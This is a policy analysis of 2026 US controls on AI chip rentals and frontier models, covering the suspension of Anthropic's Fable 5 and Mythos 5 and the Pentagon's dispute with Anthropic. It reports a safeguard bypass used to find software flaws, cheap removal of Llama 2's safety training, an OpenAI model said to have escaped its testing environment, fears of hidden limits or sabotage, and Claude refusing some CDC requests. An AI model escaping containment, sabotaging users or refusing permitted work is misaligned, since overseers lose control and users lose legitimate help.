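Under the exception, Microsoft can receive chips in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian cloud company has to apply for one. BIS may find American companies easier to investigate and punish, but the exception also gives American cloud companies a commercial advantage. The location of a company's headquarters is also a rough guide to risk. Prosecutors have charged the co-founder of an American server maker, among others, with smuggling. American operators still need a licence under the other part of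 the rule if they rent enough computing power to Chinese companies.

The case for including the South-East Asian countries is clear. American prosecutors have described smuggling routes through Malaysia and Thailand, and Megaspeed is based in Singapore. Indonesian officials who inspected the office of Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary found unused server racks with their chips missing, according to a *Straits Times* report cited in *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026). BIS's claim of a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" is harder to assess for Brazil, because none of the major smuggling cases has run through it.

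The rule also affects chip designers. BIS requires foundries and packaging firms to presume that certain advanced chips are meant for data centres unless they can show otherwise. These firms now have fewer ways to show this if the designer comes from a country subject to licensing. A Chinese-owned designer in South-East Asia will therefore find it harder to have a powerful chip made in Taiwan.

### Services that already existed

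A data centre that was already providing more than the threshold to Chinese companies has until 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November, to get a licence. If it carries on without one, it will "face future export restrictions".

The wording is unusual, since BIS normally threatens violators with fines. The likely reason is that BIS can require a licence only when someone exports a chip, sends it to another country or changes its use or user. A data centre that bought its chips in 2025 and keeps the same Chinese customer does none of these things. BIS can still make it hard for the company to buy its next chips, which is a serious threat to a business that replaces its hardware every few years.

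In the rule, BIS also made several assertions about whether earlier services of this kind had been legal. Morrison Foerster calls them "significant but contestable". Data-centre operators can cite the opinions of 2009 and 2014. They can also cite the guidance of 31 May 2026, under which "bona fide operators" of data centres did not have to stop using the chips they had. However, BIS did not define that term, and the reprieve covered only operators that were otherwise following the rules (Holland & Knight, 2026).

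The 2023 requirement covers chips that are "for" a company headquartered in China. If an operator bought thousands of chips to fulfil a contract with one Chinese developer, BIS could argue that the chips were for that developer, whoever owned them. This argument is plausible for a data centre with a single Chinese tenant, but much less so for a general cloud company with thousands of customers. The operators would have the stronger case on the wider question, because BIS knew for years that Chinese companies were renting chips and did not withdraw its opinions.

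### Who wrote the rule?

People who follow export controls were surprised when BIS said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule. "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan. Shortly before the release, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* had described the Commerce Department as finishing the rule itself and suggested that the rule could help the department answer its critics.

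Both accounts could be true if the Commerce Department had a draft and the other two took it over. The published text lists BIS officials as the contacts for questions, and BIS will have to process the licences. Its public disclaimer looks like an attempt to distance itself from a policy it did not choose, or at least not in this form. The disagreement matters because BIS decides what counts as a linked site and how quickly applications move.

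### Reactions abroad

South-East Asian governments accepted the aim and asked for clearer terms. Singapore said it did not condone companies using their links with the country to get around other countries' laws. Its digital minister, Josephine Teo, sought "trusted access" to chips for legitimate businesses (Ng, 2026, *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*). Thailand's vice minister for commerce said her country did not want to become a route for sending American goods to China and would look more closely at data centres. Indonesia asked its industry how the rule would affect investment.

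Malaysia may have the most to lose. It has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026), and analysts warn that closer scrutiny could slow the industry's growth. The government has told operators to comply and is checking whether companies have re-exported chips. Business leaders want official guidance and aid, according to The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026). Garekar goes further in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (2026), suggesting that the rule could "snuff out" the region's data-centre boom. That would happen only if BIS widely refused licences or delayed them for months, and it is too early to know whether it will.

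These governments have reason to object cautiously. BIS says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and it lists import restrictions and a lower status under US export law among the possible consequences. A country could be penalized for what private companies do on its territory, even if those companies break none of its own laws.

Nvidia had begun to limit the rental business before BIS acted. In early November it reportedly told foreign cloud companies to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China. Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, quotes the complaint that this "will definitely hurt business". The new BIS rule is much stricter. A company that uses 4,000 of its 10,000 H200s for Chinese customers might meet Nvidia's requirement, but it is at more than five times the BIS threshold.

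### Is renting as bad as selling?

Supporters of the rule say that a ban on sales achieves little if the buyer can rent the same chip. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, said in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that China had been exploiting such loopholes "for years". The supporters' argument is hard to dispute for training, because a developer who rents chips can download the finished model's weights and keep them after the rental ends, which gives it most of the benefit of owning the chips.

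There is still a reasonable case for renting chips to Chinese companies rather than selling them. Washington can't stop a chip in China from working, but the operator of a data centre in Malaysia can cut off a tenant in a day, and can see who is paying and how many chips they use. Rentals therefore give American officials more leverage over Chinese AI companies than sales do, especially when the companies use the chips to serve customers every day rather than to train a model once.

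The administration's policy is inconsistent on this point. By May 2026 BIS had approved sales of 75,000 Nvidia chips each to Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance for use in China. A Malaysian company now needs a licence to serve any of them with 758 chips of the same kind, about 1% as many. The licence requirement makes more sense for Blackwell chips, which Chinese companies cannot buy at all. A threshold that depended on the generation of chip as well as the total would fit the sales policy better.

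Companies can ask BIS for changes by submitting comments until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster regards the threshold and the treatment of linked sites as key issues for the industry to raise. But existing services need licences by 17 February, so operators may have to apply before they know whether BIS will change either one.

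## Can the government restrict an AI model as it restricts a chip?

In June 2026 the Commerce Department applied export controls to two AI models already in use, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The controls lasted 18 days, and no court ruled on whether they were lawful. Much of the legal doubt arises because a developer can copy a model, publish it or let people use it remotely, while a chip can be in only one place at a time.

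### Copies, access and publication

A model with a trillion parameters takes up about one terabyte if each parameter occupies one byte. It fits on a portable drive, and sending it over a gigabit internet connection takes a little over two hours. Quotas like those for chips would achieve little, because a buyer with one copy of the model can make as many more as it likes. Running those copies still requires chips, so the chip controls limit how widely a foreign company could use a stolen model.

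Most customers never receive the weights. They send a request over the internet, and the developer's servers return an answer.

| How people get the model | What they receive | Can the developer withdraw it? | Can the developer block dangerous requests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access over a network | Answers | Yes | Mostly, though users sometimes find ways round the safeguards |
| A private copy of the weights | The whole model | Only by relying on a contract | Not reliably |
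| Published weights | The whole model, for anyone | No | No, because users can retrain the model |

Retraining can be cheap. In 2023 researchers removed the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200.

### The control on model weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first tried to control model weights. Its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 created a classification, 4E091, for the weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. A cluster of 25,000 H200 chips running at 40% of their rated speed would take about four months to perform that many. Sending such weights abroad would have required a licence, with exceptions for companies based in the United States and 18 allied countries.

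BIS exempted open-weight models. It also exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight one, since there is little point in restricting a model when a rival can download a better one for free. A Chinese developer could therefore have loosened the American control by publishing a strong enough open-weight model.

The threshold was based on the amount of computation used to train a model, which is only a rough guide to what the model can do. Epoch AI estimates that training Moonshot's K2 Thinking took about 4% of the threshold amount. As training methods improve, a fixed threshold misses more of the models that might worry officials.

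Morrison Foerster notes that BIS never enforced 4E091, the control on model weights, and deleted it in November 2026, so the control list no longer has an entry for them. BIS can still write to a single company and require it to get a licence, as it had done with Anthropic in June.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. It released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners who use it to defend computer systems. Anthropic considers Mythos 5 better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts.

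At 5.21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell one company privately that it needs a licence. Anthropic now needed a licence before any foreign national, in the United States or abroad, could use either model. It had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) describes the order as the first export control on specific AI models.

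#### Why every customer lost access

Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, so blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough. A French engineer in San Francisco needed a licence as much as one in Paris. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, points out that users can easily disguise their location and that the order did not stop an American from forwarding the model's answers to a foreigner.

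Customers faced the same problem with their own staff. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to look for internal tools that automatically sent requests to the models, since a foreign employee might be using Fable 5 through one without knowing it.

The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein (2026) warned in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that such a control could lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. On 26 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, exempted the foreign employees and certain "trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but not for Fable 5.

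#### How serious was the risk?

Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify software flaws. David Sacks, who had already left his White House post, said the method enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, so it had little obvious reason to exaggerate.

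Anthropic called the finding narrow. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it objected that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases of leading models. The company later reported that several weaker models had found the same flaws, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

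Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that the order was "based on our evaluation of the risks" and that CAISI, the department's AI testing body, made such assessments, according to S&P Global (2026). But Anthropic says CAISI tested Fable 5's original and improved safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong.

The public evidence on this method favours Anthropic. The company ran the comparison itself, but it named the models, so others can repeat the test. The government has not published its assessment. Officials may still have feared that a better method would unlock the abilities that Anthropic reserved for Mythos 5 and said no other model could match.

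In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Loveless sets out the case for officials stopping a possible export immediately and settling the technical argument later. That is reasonable for a shipment waiting at a port, but suspending a model that people already use to find and repair security flaws also takes it away from defenders.

#### Was access an export?

According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Commerce relied on two legal provisions. One lets it impose interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS some basis for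 fearing such a risk, but knows of no precedent for using these grounds to require licences for all foreigners in every country.

Anthropic was also probably not exporting anything. A foreign national's access to technology inside the United States counts as a deemed export only if the company "releases" the technology to that person. Someone who uses Fable 5 receives text and never sees the weights or the code. BIS has advised since 2009 that remote use is not an export.

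The government could reply that a rival can copy some of a model's abilities through distillation, so access is a partial release. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* answers with a comparison to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and convert it into object code, which computers run. A skilled engineer can partly reconstruct source code from object code, yet the deemed-export rule does not cover object code.

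Rozenshtein suggests a different argument. If a model's answer contains information needed to build or use controlled attack software, the answer itself might be controlled technology, and the user certainly receives it. But Commerce imposed the licence requirement on the models and did not limit it to dangerous answers.

Four Members of Congress (2026), two from each party, asked Lutnick whether Commerce had followed the consultation and public notice procedure in the law on emerging technology. Kessler later said there had been no interagency review and that none was required for this kind of letter.

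Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Whether access is an export therefore remains unsettled. When BIS restricted rented chips in November, it avoided that question by requiring a licence to ship or transfer the chip. It cannot do the same for a model on American servers, because the developer ships nothing. To control access to such a model, BIS would have to defend its June theory that access is an export or ask Congress for new powers.

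#### The terms for lifting the order

Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement on 30 June. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in return to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. He did not define a breach or provide for an appeal.

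Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company trained a new filter that blocks the reported method more than 99% of the time, but also blocks harmless programming requests more often than before. The company also promised government testers computing power for joint research and earlier access to its most capable models. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, while Mythos 5 returned at first only to a set of American organisations.

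Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion, calls the arrangement a ceasefire. Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic faced the risk of another shutdown as it planned to sell shares to the public. Anthropic supports giving the government the power to block unsafe models, provided that a law sets out a transparent process based on technical facts.

The company has started work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common way to score methods of bypassing safeguards. The score would depend on how much a method adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack and how hard it is to discover. If Anthropic's tests are right, the June method would score low on the first measure.

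### Voluntary review

President Trump signed an executive order on AI security ten days before the letter to Anthropic. The order invites developers to show the government their most advanced models up to 30 days before release, and it explicitly creates no mandatory licence. Officials were to design a classified test to decide which models the order would cover.

On 26 June, with Fable 5 still offline, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, a limit the government had requested. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news". Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared a general launch, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

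Critics on both left and right say this amounts to licensing. They include the Center for American Progress, which is close to the Democrats, and the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right that published *What Should Be Done* (2026). The critics have only two cases to point to, and GPT-5.6 was delayed by only about 12 days. But Kessler supported the critics' reading when he told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary route. When Lutnick announced the return of Fable 5, he also said that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" it, as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

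The White House completed the framework in August and showed it to large AI companies without publishing it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House mostly left out open-source developers, and groups from the left and right have asked for the framework's release. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know, including whether the framework prevents American developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

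That matters to allies because the June order made no exception for them. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, but British users lost access to the model along with everyone else.

### Open-weight models

Under the June order, a Canadian lawyer needed a licence to ask Fable 5 a question. But the export rules generally do not apply to published technology and software, so a developer needs no licence to publish a model's weights, even though anyone, including the Chinese army, can then download them.

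The administration has encouraged the publication of open models. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 described them as having geostrategic value because companies and universities around the world might adopt them as standards. The August 2026 review framework would exempt lower-cost "open" models, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). However, the White House has not made open models a formal security priority. Its list of 15 critical technologies includes crypto but not open models, according to *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (Stan, 2026).

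#### Spreading technology or arming rivals

In July 2024, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made the best-known case for publishing models. He argued that China would probably steal closed models, so keeping them closed would mainly disadvantage American companies and universities. OpenAI gave a similar reason when it published two models in August 2025, saying it wanted people to be able to build on open technology from the United States.

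Opponents of open model weights point to how rivals use them. In November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had used an early Llama model to build a tool for processing intelligence. Meta said that the researchers had broken its terms and that one outdated model mattered little compared with China's own investment. Meta was probably right that the tool was unimportant, but its terms had not stopped the researchers, and it could not take the model back.

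A government power to shut down AI models would have the same limit, because a developer can switch off its own servers but nobody can switch off every copy of a published model. Two congressmen introduced an "AI Kill Switch Act" in July 2026 after an OpenAI model escaped its testing environment, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026).

#### Chinese models in the argument

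A ban on publishing American models would leave Chinese ones available, and those are already popular with American companies. Airbnb's chief executive said in October 2025 that the company's customer-service software relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. A study by MIT and the model-sharing site Hugging Face, reported by the *Financial Times* a month later, found that Chinese developers had overtaken American ones in downloads of new open models, with 17% of the total compared with 16%.

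Some lawmakers want to restrict Chinese models too. In January 2025 Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed banning AI imports from China as well as exports to it. Critics warned that Americans could face penalties for downloading DeepSeek. There is some basis for caution, because in September 2025 CAISI found DeepSeek's models much easier to trick into following malicious instructions than American ones. Agencies and companies can respond by choosing other models, without a general ban on downloads.

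Chinese open-weight models also limit what Washington can achieve by restricting American closed ones. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) argues that the June measures risked giving Chinese rivals an advantage in developing and selling competing models. Tech Brew's *Anthropic's top models are back* reports that, when the order ended, a Chinese model had just matched a leading American one on important cybersecurity tests. Later results for Kimi K3 suggest that the best American models were still well ahead in cybersecurity.

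Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones. If that gap still holds, restricting an American model would keep its general abilities from rivals for less than a year, and its hacking abilities for perhaps somewhat longer. Developers could use the delay to repair vulnerable software, but it would be of little value if the restriction kept them from using the model.

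### The fight over encryption exports

The United States has tried before to control software that anyone could copy. Until 1996 the State Department classed strong encryption as a munition. Intelligence agencies wanted to keep reading foreign communications, so American companies could generally export mass-market software only if its encryption keys were no longer than 40 bits.

A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, or about 1.1 trillion, and every extra bit doubles the number. The American version of Netscape's web browser used a 128-bit key, which has about 3 × 10²⁶ times as many possible values. The export version used a 40-bit key, and in 1995 a French student broke a message encrypted with it in eight days, using spare time on about 120 computers.

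Companies complained that foreign customers would not buy security that a student could break. The companies also had foreign competitors. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries. The rules affected Americans too, because many used the weaker browser to avoid the checks required to download the stronger one. Some of the weak export encryption remained in software for decades, and in 2015 researchers showed that attackers could still exploit it.

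The controls on software were also easy to evade. Phil Zimmermann's encryption program PGP spread abroad soon after its release in 1991. Officials investigated him for three years and brought no charges. In 1995 MIT Press published the program's source code as a book, which people could lawfully export. Volunteers in Europe later scanned the printed source code of a newer version and rebuilt the program from it.

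#### Bernstein v. United States

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method he called Snuffle and its source code. The State Department told him he needed a licence. He sued in 1995, arguing that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covered his code.

A federal judge agreed in 1996 that source code was speech, and an appeals court upheld her conclusions by two votes to one in May 1999. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas to one another, much as mathematicians use equations. The licensing system was therefore a "prior restraint", a requirement to get official permission before speaking. It gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline for a final decision and did not allow adequate court review.

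The ruling is a weaker precedent than its reputation suggests. The appeals court withdrew it a few months later to rehear the case with more judges, and the government changed the rules before those judges could decide. In 2000, another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, but it left open whether national security could justify restricting the code.

In January 2000 the Commerce Department let companies export encryption of any strength to most customers after a single technical review. People could publish source code online without a review if they notified the government. By then strong encryption was widely available abroad, online businesses depended on it, and Congress was considering bills to loosen the rules.

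#### How far the comparison holds

Controls on AI models most resemble the earlier controls on encryption in two ways. People can copy open-weight models as freely as they could copy the encryption program PGP. The government also aimed both sets of controls at foreigners, but they left some Americans with a weaker product or none.

The free-speech argument is harder to apply to AI models. Bernstein's code was short enough for another cryptographer to read and learn his idea, which nobody can do with a trillion weights. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, though it regards restrictions on open release or network access as a form of prior restraint. The defects that the Bernstein judges found in the licensing system are easier to compare with the June letter, which set no public standard for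 restoring access and left the decision to officials.

Encryption was mostly a defensive tool, whereas a model that finds software flaws can also help attackers. A capable programmer in any country could write strong encryption on an ordinary computer, but training a leading model takes thousands of advanced chips, which Washington controls. Foreign substitutes for American models therefore arrive later and in smaller numbers than substitutes for American encryption did in the 1990s, so a temporary restriction on a closed model has a better chance of working than the encryption rules had.

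The 2000 rules offer a workable model for reviewing AI. Companies showed officials a product once and could then sell it, and the requirements were public. The 2026 framework also provides for a review before release, but developers who have not seen it cannot know whether it applies to them.

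## Can the government overrule a developer's limits on how its AI is used?

Anthropic sued the Pentagon three months before the Commerce Department restricted its models in June 2026, in a separate dispute over how the American military may use them. The company refused to let the military use its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, would accept no limits beyond the law. It designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", a label more typical for companies suspected of ties to hostile governments (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*).

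Strictly speaking, the designation did not overrule Anthropic's limits. Anthropic kept them and lost Pentagon business.

### How the talks broke down

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it reached an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. The military's terms of use allowed more than ordinary customers' terms did, including offensive cyber operations, but always contained the two bans. This history comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the ruling in one of Anthropic's two cases.

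Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the bans. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can intervene when a user asks for something harmful. The version for national security agencies only records a risk score, and Anthropic cannot see that score or the military's prompts.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put similar wording into every contract for AI services. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him until 5 pm on 27 February to agree. Hegseth said that if Amodei did not, he would either designate the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, a law for securing essential supplies, to make it provide Claude without restrictions.

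Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could have "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. A day later Emil Michael, the official negotiating with Anthropic, emailed Amodei about the draft contract, saying "I think we are very close here".

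### What the designation does

The Pentagon relied on two laws. Congress passed the first, Section 3252, after a foreign intelligence service used malware on a USB drive to break into classified networks, according to the legal publication Lawfare. The second is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Different courts review decisions under the two laws (Mayer Brown, 2026), so Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March. Under the 2018 act, a company challenges its exclusion directly in the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*).

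| | Section 3252 | 2018 act |
|---|---|---|
| Whose sabotage or interference counts as a risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal trial court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful, by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |
| Position in November 2026 | Blocked | In force, with a rehearing request pending |

Section 3252 lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from contracts for sensitive national security systems. Hegseth went much further by announcing a ban on all commercial activity, and the government later conceded that no law supported it. The Justice Department told the San Francisco court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. According to Mondaq, the department said that under this designation contractors could even use Claude as a general tool to write software for a military system.

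More than 100 businesses still contacted Anthropic with concerns, and one partner replaced Claude on a Food and Drug Administration contract unrelated to defence. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could cost it "multiple billions of dollars" of revenue in 2026.

The foreign origins of these powers affect how much protection a company gets. The government normally has to warn a contractor and hear its side before barring it. Section 3252 does not require this, presumably because most of the saboteurs Congress had in mind were foreigners without constitutional rights. Anthropic, an American supplier, learned the factual basis for its designation only after it had sued. It had received no more warning than Hesai, which the Pentagon had labelled a Chinese military company. In August 2026 the D.C. Circuit ruled that the Pentagon should have given Hesai advance notice.

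### The California ruling

Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. To win on this point, Anthropic had to show that the Constitution protected its statements, that the punishment would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the statements were a substantial reason for the punishment.

The government supplied much of the evidence about its motive. Its whole rationale rested on a four-page memorandum by Michael, who wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". He dated it 2 March, one working day after Hegseth announced the outcome.

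The government replied that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused the contract terms without saying so publicly. Lin disagreed because the two bans had been in place for two years without anyone at the Pentagon calling them a security risk, and the first mention of a supply-chain risk came after the dispute became public.

She also examined Michael's warning that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. The government did not contradict Anthropic's evidence that the company can't reach a model once the military has installed it. The model does not change by itself, and an upgrade means replacing it with a new model. The government then argued that Anthropic might tamper with a future version before delivering it. Lin answered that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model and that the Pentagon decides whether to install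 it.

In her view, Section 3252 covers covert sabotage and does not cover a supplier that argues openly about terms. She also found procedural faults. Pentagon rules require the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk, but Michael, who runs research and engineering, made the assessment while negotiating with Anthropic. Nothing in the record showed that officials had considered milder measures.

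Lin found the government's other conduct hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage. Hegseth had called Claude a danger days after threatening to treat it as essential to national security. In April, officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model, and the National Security Agency had reportedly begun using it.

Anthropic won only part of its case, because Lin rejected its claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers by ordering agencies to stop using its products. Her ruling also leaves the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

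### The appeals ruling

The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result under the 2018 act in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding that the continued use of Claude in its systems posed a risk covered by the act, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The two judges concluded that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority", because it was his job to weigh the risks of a new technology, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

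Katsas had indicated this approach at the hearing in May. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that he suggested setting aside the "crazy rhetoric" and the fear of a remote off switch, because the Pentagon would still have an unpredictable model. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, said the main issue was trust and that Anthropic might well draw new red lines.

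The courts disagreed partly because they were applying different laws. The 2018 act refers to "any person", so the government did not have to portray Anthropic as an adversary. But Anthropic made constitutional arguments in both cases, and in assessing those, the judges interpreted the same events differently. The title of a post on a legal blog, Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), summarizes the argument that the government was responding to the company's refusal to accept contract terms rather than retaliating for its speech.

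The appeals judges were also more reluctant to intervene. In April, they declined to suspend the designation, contrasting a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company with having judges manage military technology during a war, MeriTalk reports.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic met the act's definition of a supply-chain risk, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. Frazier (2026) makes a similar criticism of the majority in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, arguing that it relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling even though Congress's own words point to different threats.

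On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of bad motive, and that he skipped the notice Congress required. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably grant it. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

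Until then, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for the department. The California ruling mainly protects Anthropic's business with civilian agencies and private customers.

### Who should decide?

The government's best argument is that voters choose the president and Congress but not an AI company's executives, and that a supplier that forbids a lawful use is making military policy. Officials say they object to this in principle, whatever uses the supplier bans. In February a Pentagon spokesman said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

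Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had told officials to call the company in real time if they needed an exception to a ban. Commanders could hardly depend on such calls in combat. But Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in military decisions.

The argument about altering models also has some force. Lawfare reports that the government fears a developer could build undisclosed limits into a model to reflect the developer's moral views. Refusals can hamper official work even when nobody intends harm. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to help fix the problem. Testing may not catch everything, because testers can only try the situations they think of.

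But every AI developer could hide something in a model, and the government conceded that Claude is no riskier in this respect than other models. If the danger is real, it justifies stricter testing of all suppliers. The only reason to single out Anthropic is that the Pentagon distrusts it, and much of that distrust arose from an open disagreement.

Anthropic's side of the argument starts from the principle that a supplier may set terms, and a customer who dislikes them can buy elsewhere. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another developer. He also said that the limits reflected what Claude could do reliably, and that existing law was not written for the kind of surveillance AI makes possible. If he is right about the law, a promise to stay within it protects Americans less than it seems to.

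The Pentagon says that dropping Anthropic as a supplier would not keep Claude out of other contractors' products. Lin pointed to existing limits on subcontracts with barred firms, but those limits exempt off-the-shelf commercial products, which might include Claude. A better answer is that the Justice Department itself told the court that the Pentagon could, without relying on the Section 3252 designation, direct contractors not to use Claude.

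Anthropic's supporters are more concerned about the effect on other companies. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by the technology trade association CCIA, warns that contractors now face more uncertainty about what counts as a supply-chain risk. CCIA is not neutral, since it backed Anthropic in court. Still, a company deciding whether to refuse a Pentagon demand must now consider that it could lose other defence work as well as the contract in question.

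The appeal to democracy is not enough to decide the question in the government's favor, because Congress is also elected and gave the defense secretary these powers only under certain conditions. The courts disagree about whether he met them.

### What other developers accepted

Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the break with Anthropic. It accepted use for all lawful purposes, but Sam Altman said the agreement also reflected the principles of no domestic mass surveillance and human responsibility for the use of force. Amodei, whose company competes directly with OpenAI, told his staff that the safeguards in the deal were "safety theater", according to an internal memo published by The Information.

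OpenAI's written principles resemble Anthropic's bans. The main difference is that a limit that relies on current law and Pentagon policy can weaken when officials revise them, whereas a separate contractual ban stays until both parties agree to remove it.

Google has moved towards the Pentagon's position over several years. In 2018, after employees protested, it decided not to renew its contract for Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage. The Pentagon turned to other companies and did not blacklist Google. In February 2025, Google dropped its public pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance. Hegseth's January order applies to any new contract Google signs to provide AI services to the Pentagon.

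Some employees disagree with this direction. Staff of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in a personal capacity.

### Does it affect competition with China?

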